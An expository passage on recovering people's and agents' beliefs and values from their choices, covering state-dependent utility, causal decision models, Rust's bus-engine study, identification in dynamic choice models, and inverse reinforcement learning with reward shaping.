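*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) proposes asking people what they would choose if events had stated probabilities. If Omar supposes that rain has an even chance, he will give up £1 on a dry day only for at least £4 in rain, so a pound is worth four times as much to him on a dry day. His real bets treat £1 in rain and £1 on a dry day as equally good, so he must think rain is four times as likely as a dry day, which means he gives rain a probability of 0.8. The weakness of this method is that it relies on what Omar thinks he would choose if he held a different belief.

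Tsakas avoids hypothetical choices by adding something else to bet on. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial and has a 0.5 chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. His wife doesn't know which he got, and once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which it was. The observer can then offer her bets on the drug that count only if he recovers, and others that count only if he doesn't. Within each bet, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo, so these bets reveal her probabilities.

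Suppose they show that she would give the drug a probability of 0.6 if he recovered and 0.2 if he didn't. Her overall probability for the drug has to be 0.5, so if r is her probability that he recovers,

0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 0.75

The chance that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.5 = 0.6, which is what she would have believed without a trial. If she was indifferent about the insurance before the trial, money must be worth six times as much to her if he recovers. The method fails if she thinks the drug is useless, because the two probabilities would be equal and we could not use the equation to find r. It also fails if the drug has side effects that she would care about even if he recovered.

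The observer may also learn more if the person can influence the event. The economist Jacques Drèze had this idea in 1961. Suppose Mia can seed the clouds for free, and thinks this would raise the chance of rain from 0.5 to 0.8. To get from Mia's beliefs to Omar's, we multiplied the chance of rain by 1.6 and the chance of a dry day by 0.4. If we do the same after she seeds the clouds, the chance of rain becomes 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, which is impossible. An alternative account would need multipliers a and b for which the probabilities add up to 1 in both situations:

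0.5a + 0.5b = 1

0.8a + 0.2b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so only Mia's actual beliefs fit. Baccelli proves a general version of this result, assuming that influencing the event costs nothing or always costs the same, and that the value of money in each kind of weather doesn't depend on which bet the person has taken.

Baccelli notes that the same mathematics applies to some people who have no influence and don't maximise expected utility. A cautious person might think the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and judge each bet by the worst case. They would take the chance of rain to be 0.4 for a bet on rain and 0.6 for a bet on a dry day, and these two figures can replace Mia's 0.5 and 0.8 in the calculation. So it can be easier to identify the beliefs of someone who breaks Savage's axioms than of someone who obeys them. But Baccelli adds that the range from 0.4 to 0.6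 may partly reflect a dislike of uncertainty rather than belief alone.

### Ranking news instead of bets

In Jeffrey's evidential theory, people rank pieces of news, such as "it will rain", by how welcome each would be. They can like or dislike rain for its own sake, so the theory doesn't have to assume that money has the same value in all weather. The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out in the 1960s which rankings fit the theory, but these rankings determine a person's probabilities less precisely than those in Savage's theory do.

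Suppose we set the value of hearing nothing new at 0. If probabilities P and values V fit someone's ranking of the news, so do

P′(X) = P(X) × [1 + c · V(X)]

V′(X) = V(X) / [1 + c · V(X)]

for any number c that keeps the bracket above 0 for every possible piece of news. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 might value news of rain at 1 and news of a dry day at −1. With c = 0.6, the probability of rain becomes 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and its value 1/1.6 = 0.625. A dry day has a probability of 0.2 and a value of −1/0.4 = −2.5. Rain is still better news than no news, and no news is still better than a dry day.

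These are the same numbers as Omar's, though here 0.625 and −2.5 are the values of the weather itself. The ranking doesn't determine whether this person thinks rain is more likely than not. The probabilities are unique only if there is no limit to how good or how bad news can be, since any c other than 0 would then make the bracket negative somewhere. Joyce's theorem, which covers both evidential and causal decision theory, avoids this problem by starting with a person's ranking of what is likely as well as their preferences.

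### Interest rates and unemployment

Bets on rain are about an event the bettor can't change. When people act, they also rely on beliefs about what their actions will cause. Halpern and Piermont show how to infer these beliefs from preferences.

Suppose a central banker cares about unemployment and expects the interest rate to affect it. We ask the banker to compare two interventions. One sets the interest rate at 5%, and the other does the same but also fixes unemployment at 6%. If the banker is indifferent between them, the natural explanation is that the banker expects a 5% interest rate to produce 6% unemployment anyway. If the banker expected 8%, fixing it at 6% would be an improvement.

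This test can fail when the banker is uncertain. Suppose the banker expects unemployment to be 5% if demand is strong and 7% if it is weak, with even odds, and each extra percentage point is equally bad. Then the banker is indifferent between fixing unemployment at 6% and leaving it alone, though they don't expect 6% in either case. Halpern and Piermont therefore use conditional interventions, such as "if demand is weak, fix unemployment at 5%". When demand is weak, the banker is indifferent between fixing unemployment and leaving it alone only if it is fixed at 7%.

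They prove that a person's preferences over interventions fit expected utility with some causal model exactly when they satisfy five axioms:

- **Cancellation.** Rearranging the same interventions can't make everything better. Suppose the banker thinks "cut the rate if demand is weak, otherwise raise it" is at least as good as always cutting. Then always raising must be at least as good as "raise it if demand is weak, otherwise cut it". Both comparisons depend only on whether raising is better than cutting when demand is strong.
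- **Model uniqueness.** Once the background facts are settled, the person has no doubt about the values of the other variables. All their uncertainty is about the background facts, and none is about the equations.
- **Definiteness.** After any intervention, every other variable has some value that the person would be indifferent to fixing it at, because they expect it to have that value already.
- **Centredness.** Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else.
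- **Recursivity.** Causes don't run in a circle. If the interest rate affects unemployment, unemployment can't also affect the interest rate, either directly or through other variables.

Model uniqueness can still cover people like Stalnaker's smoker, who was unsure whether smoking causes cancer or a gene explains the correlation. We can treat which theory is true as one more background fact. But the observer would then need to know the smoker's preferences over actions such as "smoke if the genetic theory is true", which the smoker has no way to carry out.

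The causal model is unique under a stronger form of definiteness, which requires each variable to have exactly one value at which the person would be indifferent to fixing it. This fails when the person values different outcomes equally. If the banker doesn't care whether unemployment is 6% or 7%, and unemployment affects nothing else the banker cares about, the banker is indifferent to fixing it at either level. A causal model in which a 5% interest rate leads to 6% unemployment then explains the banker's preferences as well as one in which it leads to 7%. If the banker cared about inflation and believed that unemployment affects it, the two models would predict different preferences.

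The probabilities of the background facts may not be unique, even when the causal model is. Halpern and Piermont let utility depend on all the variables, including the background facts, so the banker could care more about unemployment when demand is weak. A banker who gives weak demand a probability of 0.5 and another who gives it 0.8 can then have identical preferences, for the same reason as Mia and Omar. The observer learns what the banker thinks would happen in each situation, but not how likely the banker thinks each situation is.

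The theorem also requires many preferences. With three variables that each take three values, someone can leave each variable alone or set it to one of its values, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 interventions. Letting the intervention depend on one condition, such as whether demand is weak, gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 policies. Many of these are impossible in practice, since no central bank can simply fix unemployment at 6%. Halpern and Piermont consider only single decisions and leave plans with several steps for later work.

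The observer recovers the banker's own model, which may be wrong, like that of the tribe that performs a ritual to make the sun rise.

### When the observer knows the utilities

If the observer knows what someone values, only that person's beliefs remain to be inferred. Suppose Nina values a walk with an umbrella at 6 in any weather, and a walk without one at 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. She should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 0.4.

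An experimenter who could control the weather could use this to find out what she thinks causes rain. Nina can't see the sky, but the experimenter tells her the plan. With probability b, the day will be dry whatever happens. Otherwise the experimenter will set the air pressure low and let the weather follow. Suppose Nina leaves the umbrella at home once b is above 0.5. At that point the chance of rain must be 0.4, so if r is the chance of rain she expects from low pressure,

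(1 − 0.5) × r = 0.4, which gives r = 0.8

To test high pressure, the experimenter forces rain with some probability and otherwise sets the pressure high. If Nina starts taking the umbrella when the probability of forced rain passes 0.25, then 0.25 + 0.75r = 0.4, and r = 0.2. She evidently thinks air pressure affects rain. The experimenter could also move a barometer's needle without changing the pressure. If Nina switches at the same point whether the needle is high or low, she doesn't think the needle affects the weather.

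Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that this method can recover the whole network of causes that affect an agent's utility, including ones the agent can't observe. They assume that:

- the observer knows the utility function
- the agent's decision doesn't change the other variables that affect its utility, just as Nina's umbrella doesn't change the weather
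- no single decision is best in every possible environment
- the agent chooses well under every intervention that fixes or changes a variable without reference to the others, and under every random mixture of these interventions

The result holds for almost all environments. The exceptions depend on exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average.

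An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses by not making the best choice. Richens and Everitt prove that if this regret is never more than δ, the observer can still estimate each probability in the causal model. The maximum error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The observer may miss causes whose effects are weak.

In Nina's case, a regret of up to 0.5 means she may make the wrong choice when the chance of rain is between 0.35 and 0.45. If low pressure really gives a 0.8 chance of rain, the experimenter's estimate could be from about 0.71 to 0.91. If her regret is at most 0.05, the estimate will be between about 0.79 and 0.81.

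Because the agent does well under every intervention, the causal model the observer recovers must also be close to the truth. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. If Nina had false beliefs about air pressure, the observer could still calculate what she believes, but she would sometimes get wet or carry an umbrella for nothing.

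Most actions do change the world that the agent has to deal with next. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a later theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel for agents that can achieve many multi-step goals. An observer can work out from such an agent's choices how likely it thinks each action is to lead to each new situation. The error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of steps in a goal, so quadrupling the steps halves the error.

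If the experimenter is wrong about Nina's utilities, they will also be wrong about her beliefs. For example, if they thought she valued a walk with an umbrella at 5, they would expect her to switch at a 0.5 chance of rain, and would conclude that she thinks low pressure makes rain certain. They could check this by forcing either rain or a dry day at random, with odds they tell her, and would find that she switches at 0.4. This is the same method as the traveller's lottery, and it works only if Nina believes the odds and maximises expected utility. Levine notes that without further assumptions of this kind, we can't infer both an agent's goals and its model of the world from its behaviour alone.

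### What a poker player wants

Even when an observer can't identify either beliefs or values, a choice can still rule out some combinations of them. Suppose Rosa is in the last round of a poker game against Max. She has four tens and would lose only if he held the two particular cards that give him a straight flush. There is £100 in the pot, and she has to pay £50 to see his cards or fold and lose the pot. If p is her probability of having the better hand, calling is worth

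100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

pounds on average, compared with folding. If she wants money, she should call when p is above 1/3. But she may be attracted to Max and think he will be in a better mood if he wins as much as possible. She should then call only when p is below 1/3.

| | Rosa wants to win money | Rosa wants Max to win money |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks her hand is probably better | Call | Fold |
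| She thinks Max's hand is probably better | Fold | Call |

If she calls, either she wants money and thinks she has the better hand, or she wants Max to win and thinks he has the better hand. The call rules out the other two combinations, but it doesn't show which motive or which belief she has.

An observer with some idea of which beliefs and motives are likely can learn more. Suppose the observer thinks Rosa is 90% likely to want money and, independently, 90% likely to think she has the better hand. If she calls, either she wants money and thinks she has the better hand, which has a prior probability of 0.81, or she wants Max to win and thinks he has the better hand, which has a prior probability of 0.01. The observer should then be about 99% sure that she wants money. If she folds, either she wants money and thinks Max has the better hand, or she wants Max to win and thinks she has the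 better hand. Each has a prior probability of 0.09, so the observer should now think it equally likely that she wants money and that she wants Max to win.

Rosa's play in other rounds may not settle the matter. She might have played hard all evening because she thought Max would enjoy beating a strong opponent. Letting her raise as well as call or fold would give the observer more evidence, but her decision would also depend on how she expects Max to respond to a raise.

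The observer could ask Rosa what she believed. If she folds and truthfully says that she thought her hand was better, she must have wanted Max to win. But people have reasons to hide what they want. Suppose she says she was afraid of a straight flush. If she wanted money, this is true. If she wanted Max to win, she might say it to hide that. If she would always lie this way, the observer learns nothing from her answer. If she would lie only half the time and otherwise tell the truth, her answer raises the probability that she wanted money from 1/2 to 2/3.

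Economists often pay people to report their beliefs honestly. Under one common scheme, someone who reports a probability q of rain gets £[1 − (1 − q)²] if it rains and £(1 − q²) if it doesn't. Mia does best by reporting the 0.5 she believes. Omar believes 0.8, but reporting 0.8 would pay him £0.96 if it rains and £0.36 if it doesn't, which is worth 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.66 to him. Reporting 0.5 would pay him £0.75 in any weather, which is worth 0.75 to him. He therefore does better by reporting 0.5 than by reporting his belief, because the payment is itself a bet on the weather. Tsakas points out that nearly all the standard schemes assume that money has the same value whatever happens.

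Without payment, Omar has no reason to misreport his belief, but he also has less reason to think carefully. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, concludes that only "unsubstantiated verbal reports" can reveal a person's true probabilities. If Omar says 0.8 and the observer believes him, the observer can then infer from his bets that a pound is worth four times as much to him on a dry day as on a rainy one.

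## A bus mechanic's engine replacements: different goals behind the same behaviour

Mia and Omar accepted the same bets because the difference in their beliefs offset the difference in their values. But even an observer who knows exactly what someone believes may be unable to tell what they value, because a person who plans ahead may take an action for its own sake or for something it leads to years later. Economists often study this problem through the case of a bus mechanic who decided when to replace engines.

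Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided which buses should get a rebuilt engine. Keeping an old engine saves the price of a replacement, but old engines cost more to maintain and may fail with passengers on board. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), the economist John Rust tried to infer the costs Zurcher had in mind from his decisions, including the goodwill a company loses when a bus breaks down, which doesn't appear in its accounts.

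### Sixty engines

Rust's main analysis covers 104 buses and 8,156 monthly decisions. Zurcher replaced the engine in only 60 of them. Across the whole fleet, the engines he replaced had run more than 200,000 miles on average, but one had run only 82,400 and another 387,300.

This spread is too wide for a fixed rule such as "replace at 250,000 miles". Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also knew things that the records leave out, such as whether a driver had said the bus was running smoothly or whether the workshop had a free bay. The model treats these as random additions to the value of each option. Apart from them, the options are worth:

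Keep = −c(x) + γ × (expected value next month, with more miles on the engine)

Replace = −R − c(0) + γ × (expected value next month, with a fresh engine)

Here c(x) is the monthly running cost of an engine with x miles on it, R is the cost of a replacement and γ is the discount factor. Next month's values come from Bellman's equation, and the logit model uses the two totals to give the probability that Zurcher replaces the engine.

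Rust's program tried many sets of possible costs. For each set, it solved Bellman's equation and calculated how likely Zurcher's actual decisions would have been. His estimates are the costs that made those decisions most likely.

In the version discussed here, Rust assumed that running costs rise in a straight line with mileage, set c(0) to 0, and fixed γ at 0.9999 per month. For the newer buses, the estimated replacement cost was 11.7 units, and running costs rose by 0.0048 units a month for every 5,000 miles. Zurcher's choices can't show how many dollars a unit is worth, but his accounts can. Replacing one of these engines cost $9,499, so a unit is about $810, and running costs rise by about $3.91 a month for every 5,000 miles. (Rust gives $3.75, but his published estimates imply the higher figure.)

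For a group of older buses from 1975, the rise was only about $1.70. This difference explains why Zurcher replaced the newer engines 57,600 miles earlier on average, although they cost about 25% more to replace. He seems to have thought that their running costs rose more than twice as fast.

### A Zurcher who ignores the future

Rust also estimated the costs with γ set to 0, which describes a man who compares only this month's costs. For the newer buses, the two accounts look like this:

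| | Looks ahead (γ = 0.9999) | Ignores the future (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost in units | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| Dollars per unit | $810 | $1,145 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | $3.91 | $126 |
| Extra monthly running cost at 300,000 miles | $235 | $7,550 |

A mechanic who ignores the future would pay $9,499 to replace an engine only if the old one were costing him a very large amount this month, whereas one who looks ahead would pay it to avoid a modest extra cost every month for years.

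The forward-looking account fits the records better, but not by much. If Zurcher had ignored the future, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time for the newer buses and 5% for the 1975 ones. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All* (Ferrall, 2023) found that the original program had rounded the mileage wrongly in months with a replacement, but correcting this made almost no difference to the test.

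However, the test depends on the assumption that costs rise in a straight line. When Rust tried more flexible curves, the difference in fit shrank. When he let the running cost at each mileage be any number, the two accounts fitted equally well. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) cites a general proof of this by the economist Charles Manski. For any person who plans ahead, we can describe another who doesn't but makes the same choices, by counting the future costs of each action as present ones.

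Rust chose between the accounts using two pieces of evidence that did not come from Zurcher's decisions about engines. He knew enough about buses to reject the account with γ = 0, because its figure of $7,550 a month is absurd. He also showed Zurcher several curves for the chance of replacing an engine at each mileage and asked which best matched his own behaviour. Zurcher chose the ones that level off at 7% or 8% a month after 350,000 miles, as the forward-looking model with straight-line costs predicts.

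Even with straight-line costs, Rust could not say exactly how patient Zurcher was. Changing the discount factor γ to 0.98 or 0.999999 made almost no difference to the fit, because a less patient man with a cheaper replacement would wait about as long. Economists therefore usually choose a discount factor in advance. Reactions to something that affects only future costs, such as news that fuel will cost more next year, could help to estimate it, because someone who ignored the future would not react. But Abbring and Daljord (2020) show that assuming something affects only future costs doesn't always single out one discount factor.

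### What an economist has to assume

Magnac and Thesmar worked out exactly how much the choices leave open. They assume that the agent has correct beliefs about how situations develop, so the difficulty with Omar doesn't arise. To recover the utilities, an economist must still fix three things in advance:

- the discount factor
- how the random additions to each option's value vary
- the present and future utility of one option, in every situation

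Once the economist fixes these, only one set of utilities for the other options fits the choices. Fixing these differently gives a different set that fits equally well.

Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals with two options in each, which makes 180 utilities, but at most 90 numbers can be estimated from the records: the chance of replacement in each interval. Rust supplied the missing information by assuming that an engine costs the same to replace at any mileage and that c(0) is 0. The first assumption would be wrong if, for example, a worn engine were worth less as scrap.

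Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show how much such assumptions can matter. They imagine a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9, being in the market has a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and a firm that leaves can sell its equipment for 10. The discount factor is 0.95. An economist sees when the firm enters and leaves and knows its profits before fixed costs, but has to guess one of the three figures. Economists often set either the resale value or the fixed cost to 0.

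| | True values | Resale value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resale value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering when demand is low | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, with a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, with entry costs cut by 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

All three columns describe a firm that behaves the same way at present. The second column illustrates this. A firm that really can sell its equipment for 10 next period has an asset worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 as soon as it enters. If we assume the equipment is worthless, we have to lower the entry cost by 9.5. The real firm also loses 0.5 by keeping the equipment for another period, because it gets its 10 later, so we have to add 0.5 to the fixed cost.

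### Predictions that survive a wrong assumption

The last two rows of the table show that a wrong assumption spoils some predictions but not others. The true entry cost is 9, so a subsidy of 0.9 and a 10% cut in the entry cost are the same policy. An economist who treats the policy as a subsidy of 0.9 predicts the firm's response correctly with any of the three sets of costs. If the economist treats it as a 10% cut, the prediction depends on the assumed entry cost. With an entry cost of 113.5, the cut is worth 11.35, and the economist predicts that the firm will enter almost every time. With an entry cost of −0.5, the cut takes away a small benefit, and the economist predicts that the firm will enter less often.

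Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove which predictions are safe in general. It is safe to predict the effect of adding an amount known in advance to any payoff, or of multiplying every payoff by the same number. Predicting the effect of removing an option is safe if the removal doesn't change how situations develop. It is not safe to predict the effect of changing just one cost by a percentage, or of giving one group another group's costs. Predictions about changes in how situations develop are usually unsafe too, unless the changes concern something whose effect on profits the economist already knows, such as swings in demand.

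Rust used his estimates to predict how many engines Zurcher would buy at other prices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that such predictions are unreliable if the cost of replacing an engine depends on its mileage and the price rise is a percentage of that cost. The predictions also depend on the discount factor. Rust's two accounts of Zurcher predict the same behaviour at the price he actually paid, but the account in which he ignores the future predicts a much stronger reaction when the price changes.

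Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested the point on American farmland. An earlier model of when farmers plant crops assumed that leaving land out of crops has no fixed cost or benefit. The team replaced this assumption with data on what fields sold for, since a field's price should reflect everything its owner can expect to gain from it. The prices were inconsistent with the assumption. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to better returns on crops, but they predicted opposite effects from a fertiliser tax.

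If a prediction isn't safe, it may still be possible to give a range. In *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show how to calculate the highest and lowest answers, such as a policy's average benefit, that fit the observed choices. For the firm facing a 10% cut, the range would span at least 72.5% to 99.8%. Assuming that entry costs can't be negative would raise the lower end to 73%.

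### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists have the same problem when they want a machine to learn a task by watching an expert. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions under which a given behaviour is the best possible.

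If rewards depend only on the agent's situation, the condition is that in every situation, the agent's usual action must lead on average to a next situation at least as valuable as any other action would. Oh derives this from Bellman's equation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of 0 everywhere always meets the condition, because every situation is then worth 0 and any behaviour is as good as any other.

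Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the reward functions that fit. One of their methods, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) describe it in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, picks the reward function that makes the agent's usual action beat the next best by as much as possible. This excludes a reward of 0 everywhere, but the agent might in fact be close to indifferent between its actions. The method also needs a good estimate of what the agent would do in every situation, including situations it rarely visits.

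Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead give each possible reward function a prior probability and update it with Bayes' rule. This lets an observer use what they already know, as Rust did when he rejected the $7,550. But if two reward functions predict the same behaviour, watching the agent never changes their relative probability. An observer who starts out thinking one is twice as likely as the other will still think so after a million observations.

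### A corridor with two explanations

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a large family of reward functions that lead to the same behaviour. They were studying reward shaping, which means giving a program extra rewards as hints while it learns. Careless hints can teach it the wrong thing. A program that gets a reward for every step towards a goal, for instance, may learn to walk back and forth. They proved that hints of the following form never change which behaviour is best:

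new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ, called a potential, gives each situation a number. The agent gains the discounted potential of the situation it enters, s′, and loses the potential of the one it leaves, s. Walking back and forth then gains nothing, because when the agent leaves a situation, it loses what it gained by entering. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, alters the best behaviour in some environments.

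Suppose an agent, which we can call the goal-seeker, is in a corridor with a start, a middle and a goal room. At each step, it can go forward or stay put. It gets a reward of 10 for entering the goal room, which ends the walk, and no reward for anything else. With a discount factor of 0.9, the middle is worth 10 and the start is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

If we use these values as the potential, the new rewards are:

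| Step | Goal-seeker's reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 |

An agent with the new rewards gets nothing from the goal. It just dislikes standing still, so we can call it the restless agent. Both agents walk straight to the goal room.

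They also prefer going forward by the same amount. From the middle, the goal-seeker gets 10 by going forward or 0.9 × 10 = 9 by waiting a step, a difference of 1. The restless agent gets 0 by going forward or −1 by waiting, which is the same difference. If both follow the logit rule, each goes forward from the middle 73% of the time, so how often they hesitate doesn't distinguish them.

The restless agent would behave this way even if it ignored the future completely, like the Zurcher with γ = 0. The firm's three sets of costs also differ by a potential. Setting the resale value to 0 amounts to giving a potential of 10 to being in the market and 0 to being out of it.

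### Locking the door

An observer could lock the door to the goal room, so that an agent in the middle stays where it is when it pushes forward. The goal-seeker can then no longer gain anything, so it is indifferent between pushing and standing still.

The restless agent's behaviour depends on exactly what it dislikes. If it loses 1 by choosing to stay, its rewards depend on its actions. It then loses nothing by pushing at a locked door, so it keeps pushing, and the observer can tell the two agents apart. But if it loses 1 whenever it ends a step in the room where it began, its rewards depend on transitions between situations. It then loses as much by pushing at the door as by standing still, so it too is indifferent between them.

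The two agents also match at the start. The goal-seeker doesn't care whether it walks to a locked door. The restless agent doesn't care either, because it would lose the same total whether it stayed at the start or moved to the middle. If it stayed at the start for ever, it would lose 0.9 at every step, a total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. In the middle it would lose 1 at every step, a total of 10, but from the start these losses begin one step later, so they come to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

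This holds however the observer rearranges the corridor. Along any route, the agent gains each situation's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. The only potential that doesn't cancel is that of the starting place, which the agent loses without having gained. Every route from the start is therefore worth 9 less to the restless agent than to the goal-seeker, so the same routes are best for both.

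But to keep matching the goal-seeker, the restless agent needs the right reward for every new transition. Suppose the observer opens a passage straight from the start to the goal room. The goal-seeker values it at 10, which is 1 more than the usual route, so the restless agent would have to get a reward of 1 from the passage. Or suppose the observer removes whatever made the goal room valuable, a test of the same kind as spoiling a rat's food. The goal-seeker loses interest, and the restless agent would match it only if it got a penalty of 10 for entering the empty room. Either test would distinguish the goal-seeker from an agent that simply dislikes standing still. Neither would rule out an agent with exactly the right extra likes and dislikes, but an observer could reasonably think such an agent very unlikely.

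### What separates the two agents

Changing the discount factor can distinguish the two agents even if their rewards attach to transitions. With the door locked and a discount factor of 0.5, staying at the start for ever gives the restless agent a total discounted penalty of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Walking to the middle and staying there gives it a penalty of 0.5 × (1 / 0.5) = 1, so it now prefers to walk, while the goal-seeker is still indifferent.

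With the door open, two discount factors are enough to measure both motives. Let g be what the agent gains by entering the goal room and d what it loses by standing still. In the middle, it prefers going forward to waiting a step by

g − (γg − d) = (1 − γ)g + d

With a discount factor of 0.9, 0.1g + d equals 1 for both agents, and also for an agent with g = 5 and d = 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expression becomes 0.5g + d, which is 5 for the goal-seeker and 1 for the restless agent. An observer who measures 1 in the first case and 5 in the second can subtract the first equation from the second to get 0.4g = 4, so g is 10 and d is 0.

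This requires two sets of choices that differ only in how much the agent discounts the future. A change in interest rates might provide them for a firm. For a person, the observer might make each step take longer, but that might also make standing still more unpleasant, which would change d.

Different layouts can also help tell goals apart, as the locked door did when the restless agent's rewards attached to its actions. Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), note that Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) had reduced the ambiguity by combining an agent's behaviour on several tasks. But only some differences between tasks help. A longer corridor with the same choice at each step would not distinguish an agent that wants to reach the end from one that loses a suitable amount of reward by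 choosing to stay.

The observer can also assume that the rewards depend only on which room the agent enters. This rules out the restless agent, which loses 1 for staying in the middle but nothing for arriving there from the start. The assumption is less useful in some layouts. If an agent has to cross from one side of a building to the other at every step, a gain of 9 for each arrival on the left and a loss of 10 for each arrival on the right cancel out, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the observer could never detect them. In 2021, Kim and colleagues studied which layouts allow an observer to identify the rewards.

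The assumption may be false. Someone who goes to the shop every day may care more about the walk than about the shop.

### When the difference doesn't matter

Skalse and colleagues argue that an observer should ask what the inferred rewards will be used for. Each source of data leaves some differences between reward functions undetected, but some differences don't matter for a given use. The data are good enough for that use if none of the undetected differences affect it.

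Someone building a robot to walk down the same corridor could use either set of rewards, because both make the robot walk to the goal room. If the robot might meet a locked door, the builder needs to know whether the rewards attach to actions. Someone who wants to help the original agent also needs to know what the agent wants, because the goal-seeker might be glad to have whatever is in the goal room brought to it, whereas the restless agent would rather go for a walk.

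Economists reached a similar conclusion when they worked out which predictions are safe. But they found that an observer can predict an agent's behaviour correctly and still misjudge how much better or worse off the agent will be. For example, if all of a firm's payoffs are multiplied by the same number, an observer can safely predict what the firm will do, but not how much it will gain. Doubling every payoff doubles the firm's total value, so the gain equals the original total, which the observer doesn't know.

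### Representing which values serve which

An observer who has explained someone's past choices may still not know what that person would think of something new. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never shown this by running away from one because he has never met one. An AI meant to act on people's values would need to predict many such preferences, including ones about unprecedented technologies and disasters.

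Statistics can sometimes predict preferences in new situations. A music service, for example, can use the tastes of similar listeners to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. Statistical prediction is harder when the situation is very personal, and impossible when nobody has faced it before. Yet people easily predict preferences in such situations. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values being healthy and a scorpion threatens that.

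He concludes that a model of someone's values should represent which values serve other values. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want the flu. A utility function can assign one number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it can't show that she values the first because of the second. An observer that saw her at the clinic might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and so learn nothing about her attitude to flu.

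He proposes calculating the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and the impact of o on x is the product from the penicillin example:

Impact(o, x) = [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)] × [V(x) − V(not x)]

De Font-Reaulx adds that the probabilities should be those for an intervention, as under the causal rule in the smoking example.

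Suppose Miriam thinks she has a 0.9 chance of avoiding the flu without the vaccine and a 0.96 chance with it. Avoiding the flu is worth 100 to her, and the injection is worth −1. Being vaccinated is then worth 0.06 × 100 − 1 = 5. If a company invents a painless nasal spray that she believes would raise her chance to 0.98, the observer can predict that she will value it at 8. An observer that had stored only the value of 5 for being vaccinated could not predict this. As with the chocolate, the sum should include only the direct effects of being vaccinated.

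Standard inverse reinforcement learning can represent some of this structure. In the corridor, the goal-seeker's reward function is 0 for entering the middle, but its value function there is 10, and the difference is entirely instrumental. De Font-Reaulx accepts that models of how situations lead to one another provide the basic tools. But the observer has to include the flu among the situations and then find out where the rewards are. Miriam's trip to the clinic would also make sense if she dreaded illness less but needed a vaccination certificate for her job. If she heard that this year's vaccine didn't work and went anyway, the certificate would be the better explanation.

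De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when someone's values rest on a mistake. He imagines a person who smokes only because they falsely believe it barely affects their health, and asks whether an AI should help them get cigarettes. An AI that stored a single number for how much this person values smoking could not tell them apart from someone who knows the risks and wants to smoke anyway.

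## A dieter who buys a doughnut: reading values back from faulty decisions

A dieter sets out for a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. When he gets to the shop, he turns aside and buys a doughnut. An observer who assumes that people choose well will conclude that he wanted one. But another branch of the same shop was closer to where he started, and someone who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there.

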